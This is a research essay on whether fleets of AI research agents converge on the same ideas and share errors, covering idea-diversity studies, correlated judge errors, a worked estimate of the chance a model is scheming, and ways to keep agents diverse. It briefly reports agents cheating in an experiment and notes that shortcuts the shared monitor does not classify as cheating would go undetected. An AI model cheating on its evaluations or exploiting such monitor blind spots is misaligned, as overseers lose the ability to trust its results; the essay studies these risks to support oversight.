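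*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a simpler experiment in which models were asked to choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of the calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the favourite was over a million times as likely as its rivals, a gap of more than 14 nats. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, but a value of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces this to training that teaches models to follow instructions. Picking an option is far simpler than planning research, so a fleet of agents need not be this uniform. If it were, running more copies would add almost nothing.

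Post-training seems to change which idea a model gives first much more than which ideas it can produce. When Zhang and colleagues asked the preference-trained Tülu model for several poems with a probability for each, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

Shared reading and shared scores can't explain any of these results, because the models had no papers to read and no leaderboard. Both probably matter a lot in a working fleet. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment all ran on the same model, but the method they converged on varied from failure to failure, and the model's training alone doesn't explain that. To measure each cause within a fleet, researchers would have to change the model, the reading list and access to the leaderboard one at a time.

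### A study of 219,655 research ideas

Tang and Yang ran the largest test of whether different models produce different research ideas. They grouped published papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas across 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Within these areas, they assembled 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Each research agent received the titles and abstracts of one set and had to propose a new idea. Most agents could also search for further papers, but only those already published at the time.

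Each agent paired one of five language models with one of five frameworks. The simplest framework, Zero-shot, used a single prompt. AIScientist criticised and revised its own idea over several rounds. ResearchAgent worked out a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, with a check at each stage. Agent Laboratory simulated a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist ran a tournament between hypotheses. All five frameworks prompted the models for novel ideas. Out of 232,800 runs, 219,655 produced a usable idea.

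Tang and Yang compared breadth, the average distance between ideas in the same area. It was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers. They then measured how far each idea was from the average of its five starting papers. The agents' ideas were 0.322 away, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five were 0.410 away.

| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from starting papers |
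|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AIScientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.289 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.562 | 0.314 |
| Hermes-4-14B | 0.553 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.545 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0.572 | 0.319 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Using different models helped a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with an average breadth of 0.550 for the five models individually. The increase of 0.020 is about two fifths of the gap to the human figure. Changing the framework helped about as much, since ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart, compared with an average breadth of 0.554 for the individual frameworks. If training were the main obstacle, we would expect changing the model to help more than changing the prompts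 and software. On this evidence, a research group that can use only one model could get a similar benefit by varying how it runs the agents.

Mathematics was the exception: the agents' ideas were slightly more spread out than the human papers, by 0.008, though the difference was not statistically significant. The agents' ideas still stayed closer to the starting papers than the later human work did. Tang and Yang don't explain the exception, and with only ten mathematical areas it could be chance.

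The Agent Laboratory results don't fit well with the theory that shared reading causes the narrowness. Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers but had the lowest breadth of any framework. This may be because its prompt asked for the machine-learning models and datasets to use in the experiment, whatever the field. Papers on forest governance and papers on microbial communities could then both lead to a proposal to train a model on some data. Researchers can accidentally narrow the range of ideas by giving every agent the same template.

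Most of the novelty was in methods. A language model classified 90.4% of the ideas as containing a method missing from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% as containing a new research question. The shortage of new questions matters little when agents are given a fixed problem, such as weak-to-strong supervision, but it matters more in the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues imagine, when agents also choose the problems.

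### How much the study can support

Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was the only proprietary one. Because of its price, Tang and Yang used it for only 2,400 runs, all starting from 2022 papers. Its ideas were the narrowest of all, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the human papers in the same sample. This doesn't support the hope that stronger models explore more widely, but one model and one year of papers are not enough to establish the opposite.

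The human figures are not quite comparable with the agents' figures. For breadth, Tang and Yang measured the starting papers themselves. Ideas that each combine five papers tend to lie somewhere between those papers, and so closer together than the papers do. A gap of only 7.5% is perhaps smaller than one might expect. For distance, they counted any later human paper that cited at least one of the five. Researchers often cite a paper for a minor reason, such as a measurement technique, whereas the agents had to build on all five papers at once.

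Published papers are also a selection from what people try. Researchers drop a project when someone else publishes it first, reviewers reject work that looks too familiar, and failed attempts mostly go unpublished. This makes the published record more varied than the work behind it. The agents' ideas were not filtered this way, and nobody carried them out. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), notes that generated ideas often get worse when someone carries them out. Agents that run experiments might diverge as their first ideas fail, or they might all fall back on the same safe method.

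Wording can also distort the distances. In an example from Deng and colleagues, an embedding model gave two human suggestions a similarity of only 0.37, though both amount to eating more fruit. Two suggestions from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app. Such measures can make people look more diverse than they are. Tang and Yang reduced the problem by having a language model extract the research question and method from every paper and idea before measuring distances. Some distortion may remain, and even a small amount would matter because the whole gap is 0.045.

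The pattern held in 11 of the 12 fields, for every framework and model, and a second measure of breadth gave the same result. It is reasonable to conclude that these agents' proposals were somewhat more alike than published papers, but the study does not show that they were more alike than human proposals would have been under the same conditions.

### Models from different developers

Evidence on a wider range of models comes from tasks much simpler than research. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or describing a product, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. A model's answers to the same request were very similar. Their average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different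 requests.

Outputs from different models were nearly as similar to each other, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.81, and both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" when describing a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps. They suggest shared data and contamination with text from other models as possible reasons for the similarity, but do not establish the cause.

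Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. This suggests that answers repeat each other more than the shared request explains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers implies.

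Schaeffer and colleagues also reran the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Of the new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 13.6% to a weaver, and the rest to things ranging from a pickpocket to a glacier. Most of the rarer comparisons came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors per answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of different metaphors was 1.86. Across all twelve topics tested, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the older models. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the description of two groups, but in their data, models from three competing developers usually give the same answer.

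Neither paper compares models with people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that say "river" four times out of five could be reproducing human habits quite accurately. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages and found that the models gave more uniform answers in every language. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between people's answers. Taken at face value, these averages mean that switching models removes about half of the excess similarity relative to people.

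That is close to the two fifths in Tang and Yang's study, although the tasks and measures differ too much for the agreement to mean much. In the invented example above, the models seem to lie between the extremes, because their favourites partly overlap. Mixing models from different developers should therefore make a fleet's ideas somewhat more varied, but considerably less than the same number of independent sources would. Neither of Anthropic's experiments tests this for alignment research, because all their agents ran on versions of Claude. The comparison also covers only the ideas that models propose, and models with different ideas can still make the same mistakes when they judge results.

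### Human researchers converge too

Human researchers probably often converge too, which makes convergence among agents less worrying. Researchers in one field attend the same conferences, learn from the same teachers, read the same papers and apply to the same funders. Palmer's study, for example, turned gastroenterologists away from bacteria. Psychologists have also found that individuals get stuck on early ideas. In studies that Deng and colleagues review, product developers who had seen examples produced fewer and less novel ideas, and people borrowed from examples even after experimenters told them not to. Experts were more susceptible than novices, and ideas began to narrow within days of repeated idea generation.

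On this view, a fleet should not be faulted for choosing self-training nine times out of nine, because nine people from the same laboratory might do the same. Critics who compare agents with the whole scientific literature hold them to a standard that no research group meets.

The reply has force, but people start with different knowledge and become more alike as they read and talk to each other, while copies of one model start out the same. In Zollman's simulations, a second method stays in use only because the scientists start with random beliefs. Identical scientists would all choose the same method in the first round. Deng and colleagues tested this kind of difference by asking people and separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time and with nearly identical instructions. They sorted the ideas by meaning to avoid the problem with embeddings. By default,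 the sessions' ideas were less diverse as a group than people's, and raising the temperature did not close the gap. They got similar results with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference isn't confined to an old model.

They also found that suitable prompts could make the model's ideas more varied than the human ones. Copies of the same model can therefore produce different ideas, and how varied a fleet's ideas are depends at least partly on the prompts its operators choose. The result doesn't show whether the same prompts would work for research that takes days, since proposing a fitness product requires no experiments.

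Human and machine convergence may also reinforce each other. In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues, a model suggested research directions to AI researchers. The suggestions included two pairs of near-duplicates, both about uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images, a highly cited theme. If many people in a small field ask the same model what to work on next, they could end up with the same project. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which AI tools raised individual researchers' productivity but reduced the range of topics that science as a whole explored. AI may therefore have already narrowed the recent human papers that researchers hope to use as a baseline for measuring how narrow AI agents' work is.

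For a funder, it may not matter much whether people or agents are more diverse. A fleet of agents can be narrower than the alignment field and still be valuable if it works on directions the field has neglected. In Tang and Yang's study, the agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that became most common in the following year, against 36.5% for later human papers, and they resembled less-cited work. Tang and Yang count both results as weaknesses, but one would expect low overlap with later human work whether the agents' ideas were neglected or simply poor, and nobody can tell which without trying some of them.

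### A fair comparison with the alignment field

A direct comparison would give people and agents the same starting point. Suppose 20 alignment researchers each received the same short briefing on weak-to-strong supervision and spent two days proposing and testing methods alone. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers, their time would cost $48,000. Twenty agents would also work alone, with the same briefing and scoring server. If five agents ran on each of four developers' models, the experiment could also show how much diversity a second or third developer's model adds.

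Both groups would have to submit every attempt, including those they gave up on after an hour. This would remove the advantage that publication gives to human work. Someone would then rewrite all the methods in a common format, and judges would sort them into families without knowing which group each came from. The organisers could compare which test questions each trained model got wrong to find out whether the attempts differed in substance.

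The sample of researchers would need to reflect the field, including its cliques in proportion. Twenty people from one company might look as uniform as a fleet of agents, and twenty from unrelated disciplines would look more diverse than alignment research is. The researchers could use AI to write code, as most already do, but not to suggest methods. That rule is hard to enforce. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the submissions as a baseline.

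In a second stage lasting another two days, the members of each group could read one another's results. Human researchers might keep their methods out of pride or conviction while agents switch to the leading method at once, or the agents might be slower to switch. Transient diversity depends as much on how quickly a group converges as on how varied its methods are at the start.

An easier first step would be to take the ideas that human researchers contributed to Anthropic's August experiment and check whether they vary more than an equal number of the agents' early methods for the same failures. The agents had all read the same guide first, so the result would understate how varied their methods could be without it, but it would at least compare people and agents on the same alignment problems.

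## When agents share the same errors

The last premise of the case for agents (premise 5) is that the field will recognise a good result when a few of the attempts produce one. This can fail no matter how varied the attempts are, because judges who all make the same mistake will reject the same good idea, and their agreement will make the rejection look well founded.

### A right answer that loses the vote

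In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen language models answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But a majority vote of all fifteen was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model (90.5%). The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

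The group almost always had the right answer available, but voting lost about one in seven of those answers. As Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a crowd is accurate when its members' errors are only weakly correlated, which is different from having a wide spread of estimates. Ten thermometers that read between three and eight degrees too high give varied readings, but their average is still too high.

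Judges also have particular trouble with answers better than their own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. This is a problem for the proposal, since the reason to fund unusual directions is that they may lead to ideas the usual judge would have missed. Shared errors can stop every agent from thinking of an approach, or cause a judge to reject it after an agent has found it.

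Shared errors are more serious on some tasks than on others. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp ones, such as writing a working program, to fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they rarely get it wrong. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

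### Ten favourable papers

The hardest of these judgements is whether a new model is safe to deploy, which somebody has to decide at the end of the research. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps to study the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

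One way is for individual papers to contain mistakes that nobody notices. But the assessment can also fail when every paper is sound and states its own uncertainty correctly, if whoever combines the papers treats their uncertainties as independent. Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlation to three sources:

- The agents share weights, architectures and training data. If developers trained them against the same reward model, they also inherit its biases.
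- The human reviewers have biases in common, so the same kind of mistake can get past all of them.
- The research itself relies on common methods, assumptions and concepts. Ten papers might all depend on one theory of why agents behave as they do.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and agents write ten papers about it. Each paper has a 0.9 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming, so a favourable paper is three times as likely if the model is safe. If all ten papers are favourable and they are independent, the odds that the model is scheming fall to 1 to $3^{10}$, or 1 to 59,049, a probability of about 0.002%.

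Now add a 10% chance that all ten papers share a flawed assumption that would have made them favourable whatever the truth. The probability that the model is scheming becomes

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9\times 0.3^{10}}{(0.1 + 0.9\times 0.3^{10}) + (0.1 + 0.9\times 0.9^{10})} \approx \frac{0.100}{0.100 + 0.414} \approx 0.19.$$

The ten good results raise the probability of the flaw from 10% to 39%. If the flaw is real, the papers provide no evidence about scheming, so the chance of scheming is still one half. This case accounts for nearly all of the 19% overall chance of scheming.

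| Papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 19% |
| 20 | below 0.000001% | 32% |

After the fourth paper, each further favourable paper makes the model look more dangerous. Sound research on a safe model would produce an unfavourable paper about one time in ten, so the flaw becomes a more likely explanation as the run of favourable papers grows. Nine favourable papers and one unfavourable one would leave only a 0.04% probability that the model is dangerous, because the flaw would have made all ten favourable. Real flaws rarely affect every paper. Still, agents can produce hundreds of papers, and a reviewer who sees no unfavourable results among them has reason to be suspicious.

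Real dependencies can also be much harder to find than a single shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third reports whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but those two together determine the third. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

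Human researchers share assumptions too. For example, a large study of ulcers reached the wrong conclusion because it used an unsuitable stain. Other sciences usually find such errors when later work contradicts them, but an error in alignment research might go unnoticed until a developer deploys a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make the problem worse, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. These are arguments about future research programmes, and nobody has measured the correlation between alignment papers written by agents.

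### How often models make the same mistake

The closest measurements of shared errors come from questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

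Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, since two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

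which is 0 when two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had higher values, even in comparisons between developers.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from a wide range of models without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same test, with 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The preference remained for every judge after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks, and they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

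Goel and colleagues also found that, in weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model gained more from a weak teacher's labels when the two made different errors. So different errors help in training as well as in judging, although the relationship was much weaker once the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still share many errors. A common way to express this is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel,

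$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated it for models choosing the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
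|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose one judge is wrong 8% of the time and a second, equally accurate judge agrees with it. The chance that both are wrong is 0.75% if their errors are independent, but about 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

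Large panels don't solve the problem, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 1/ρ. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and on those they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation slightly.

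The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of this, even though all models tend to get hard questions wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that controlling for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between the leading models on their main dataset, and in Kohli's main test it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. A more serious objection is that Kohli counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the majority of 100 people, so nine models that agree on an ambiguous sentence may share a reasonable reading rather than an error. The result was similar on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, which weakens this objection.

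The same human labels allow a rough comparison with people. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people because the standard of correctness is itself a human majority, but it still suggests that disagreement among human reviewers has some value, since random mistakes, unlike shared ones, tend to cancel out in a group.

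Strong judges can still be the better choice when their errors are more correlated. A majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for five open-weight models whose errors were much less correlated. But the advantage almost disappeared on 300 comparisons about the safety of answers, where the three leading models averaged 71% and their majority vote did slightly worse, at 68%. Judgements about safety are closer to alignment research than most of the other questions in these studies.

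Voting can work on reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models can identify correct solutions better than a model trained to score each step. This happens when wrong answers vary, so that no single one gets many votes. But judges of research often face a yes-or-no question, such as whether a direction deserves more funding, and then all the judges who are wrong give the same answer.

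### When every fleet has the same judge

Reviews of scientific papers come closer to the judgements that a fleet's output would need. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists then rated 2,960 criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' human reviews. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in 21% of comparisons, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviewers averaged almost nine.

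GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer raised, and most of those were correct, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel would catch problems the humans miss. But a panel of three AI reviewers would find only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers made, so it would be a poor replacement for them.

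*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' ratings of machine-learning papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human ratings. The second figure is low partly because human ratings are noisy. But when two AI reviewers agree, they may well be responding to something that human experts don't value.

A shared judge can produce a monoculture even if the agents it judges are diverse. Suppose ten laboratories run fleets on ten unrelated models, but all use the same model to decide which results to pursue. Directions that this judge undervalues would lose support in every laboratory, and agents that see the scores would shift towards work that scores well. After a few rounds, the range of research would depend more on the judge than on the agents. No experiment has tracked this over many rounds, but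 Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which is the kind of bias that would cause it.

Anthropic's August experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 in three roles. It powered both the agents and a monitor that read each method's code and could block it before training. After the runs, it also reviewed the suspicious logs and confirmed 39 cases of cheating. If the model does not classify some kind of shortcut as cheating, an agent could take it, the monitor could approve it, and the case would not appear among the 39.

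### What held-out tests can settle

Objective tests offer the best protection against such errors. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks so that the score would not depend on anyone's opinion of a method. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the automated audits, which tried to provoke it in conversations of up to five turns.

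An agent can't pass such a test just by sharing a mistaken belief with its reviewer, because the trained model has to behave differently. The test also protects unusual ideas, since a method nobody likes can still get the highest score. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, which supports using several measures.

The protection is incomplete even here. Some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade written answers, so errors that the grader shares with the agents can go undetected. A benchmark can also only test for a failure that someone already knows about. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main gaps in their approach, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

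Held-out tests therefore resolve only part of the question about scheming. In the ten-paper example, they can improve the 0.9 and the 0.3 by showing that each paper's result holds on new data, but they don't reduce the 10% unless the shared flaw would show up in that data. Suppose the flaw is assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as when it has real power. A held-out benchmark is another test, so it depends on the same assumption. Similarly, in the search for methane storage materials, repeating the simulation could not expose the mistake in the database.

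Research that looks well defined also requires judgement. An agent searching for dangerous behaviour, for example, must decide which behaviours to look for, how to test for them and how to interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the risk will grow when agents design the measures as well as the methods, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that optimises for it.

They suggest extending crisp tests partway into this area. Researchers could give agents finished projects that are newer than the agents' training data, with outcomes that are known but would have been hard to judge at the time. They could also use questions that a specialist can answer and a non-specialist can't, and see whether a method of supervision helps the non-specialist. Either approach would measure shared errors on tasks closer to research judgement than a multiple-choice test is. It is a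 fuzzy question whether the results would apply to systems more capable than any human expert.

### Putting the correlation into the calculation

Researchers could model the dependence instead of wrongly assuming independence. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for this purpose. Such a network is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which claims depend on which and a probability for each link. The ten-paper calculation is a very small network, with an arrow from the shared assumption to each of the ten papers.

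Accounting for correlated errors can correct overconfidence. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one set of answers was better than another. Counting every judge's vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each pair of answers only once did not. Counting each pair once also doesn't require estimating how correlated the judges are. A safety assessor could similarly treat all the papers that depend on one assumption as a single piece of evidence.

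Modelling is much less able to recover the right answer when judges share a mistake. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the nine models' votes, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. One could also choose judges whose errors differ, but *SLMJury* (2026) notes that this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows that when the judges are in use. In that study, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

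Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted answers. This is practical for factual questions, and they used 100 human-labelled examples for each dataset. Doing the same for scheming would require examples of advanced models known to be scheming and others known not to be. Researchers can train model organisms to misbehave, but it is disputed whether these resemble a model that developed hidden goals by itself.

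For fuzzy alignment questions, the numbers in the network would therefore be mostly guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. With ten favourable papers, a 1% chance of a shared flaw gives a 2.7% probability of scheming, and a 20% chance gives 29%. The network's structure could also be wrong, because it would leave out any assumption nobody has noticed. Some methods for supervising complex work, such as structured debates between AI systems, break it into simpler questions. Bowkis and colleagues add that these methods don't yet have a good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

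Even a rough network can show which research to do next. In the example, ten more favourable papers that depend on the same assumption would raise the estimate from 19% to 32%. Work that halved the chance of a flaw in that assumption would instead lower it to 12%. If the original ten papers had depended on two assumptions, five on each, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the estimate would have been 2.6%.

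## Ways to produce and keep diversity

No single method addresses every cause of convergence. Giving each agent its own starting point doesn't change the weights they share, and closing the shared forum stops agents from copying each other but not from having the same idea independently. A research group therefore has to combine methods, and to choose them it needs to know each one's drawbacks and which kind of correlation it removes.

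### Vague directions and finished ideas

Directed seeding takes the least work, since somebody only has to write a sentence for each agent. As Akhbari (2026) points out in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, it changes an agent's starting context, not the randomness of its choices.

While developing the April experiment, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. These agents made much less progress than agents given vague directions. One reason was that the pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, such as self-training, so the search was narrow from the start. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The other reason was that many ideas sounded principled but did not work, and an agent with a vague direction would have tried something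 else after the first bad results. These findings come from many development runs, but Wen and colleagues did not validate them at full scale.

People can write the starting ideas if a model's own list is too narrow, but this did not clearly improve scores when Chen and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks. They ran three kinds of team seven times each: one with no human idea, one in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and one in which each agent had its own, drawn from seven that experienced researchers had written. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, but the scores were too close to separate.

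Five different ideas widened the search at first. Diversity over eleven successive methods started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally used families out of eight, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams with one shared idea. Eleven methods picked at random would give about 2.5 bits. The difference between the two kinds of team disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

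The human ideas may not have differed much from the agents' own. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

Vagueness may explain why the April directions lasted and the August ones didn't. A finished idea, like those given to the August agents, may be easy to abandon because it is easy to test. These agents were told to implement their idea faithfully, improve it, and leave it if another mechanism clearly won after a fair trial. With half an hour of training per method, a trial could be over in a few rounds. An agent that has only been told to consider interpretability tools can fail with several of them without leaving its direction. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways.

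Human ideas also cost more. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, so at $150 an hour, five ideas could cost $6,000, about six times the price of inference for the five agents.

Seeding agents with different approaches removes the correlation that comes from identical starting points, but only while the agents have a reason to stay with their assigned approaches. It can't supply an approach that is missing from the list of seeds.

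### Requiring novelty

A novelty filter acts after an agent has a proposal. In the August version, a Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising the method would be to someone who knew the literature. An agent could train only methods that scored above 60 out of 100. Most solid incremental papers fall between 41 and 60, the range for sensible but non-obvious adaptations. Scores of 61 to 80 are for combinations that most researchers would not think to try. Each rejection used up one of the agent's rounds.

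The winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 64 and 66 for novelty, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas on the same failures. On the benchmarks, the filtered run beat the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. This is encouraging because the filter had blocked the methods that agents normally choose.

In the behavioural audits, the filter helped only on power seeking. The sycophancy method was barely better than the untrained model, despite its higher benchmark score. With one filtered run per failure, either result could be luck.

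For a fleet, this filter's main weakness is that it compares proposals with published work, not with the other agents' work, so five agents could all pass it with the same surprising method. To produce diversity, a filter would have to count the methods in use across the fleet. For instance, it could reject a new self-training method while more than 30% of the agents are working on self-training.

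In another test, Chen and colleagues showed that a research group can enforce such limits with an automatic check, which rejected any sycophancy method that used a forbidden kind of training. But a limit can also worsen results, since some directions are unpopular because they don't work. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the headroom when they could build their own data and 6.0% when they had to use public data unchanged. Allowing one further training mechanism raised this to 18.7%, and agents without restrictions reached 26.4%. The fine-tuning agents that could build their own data tried more methods than any other team and still came last.

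A novelty filter reduces the influence of the dominant literature on which ideas are kept. It does little to recover ideas the model can't generate, because it only screens what the agents propose, and a judge from the same model family may rate the same ideas as novel as the agents would.

### Isolation and exchange

Zollman's model predicts that a group with fewer links will be slower but more reliable on a hard problem. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, so its five agents could not see each other's results. After 150 scored methods, the team's best had closed 17.1% of the headroom, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary team.

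This is weak evidence against isolation, because each figure comes from a single run and repeats vary by more than six points. Even a real gap would be consistent with Zollman's model, in which isolated groups are behind early on. Comparing groups after a fixed number of methods mostly tests speed. The forum also held code that agents could build on, whereas Zollman's scientists share only their counts of successes.

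An experiment in *AutoScientists* shows the effects of isolation more clearly. Six agents tried to improve the training of a small language model without contact with each other. Five of them found the same first improvement, a smaller batch size, within their first two experiments. About a third of the budget went to duplicated work. The agents that got further later followed separate paths, but their solutions were incompatible and no agent could combine them. The isolated agents' best score was 0.9833 after 50 distinct experiments, compared with 0.9777 after 71 for the full team (lower is better).

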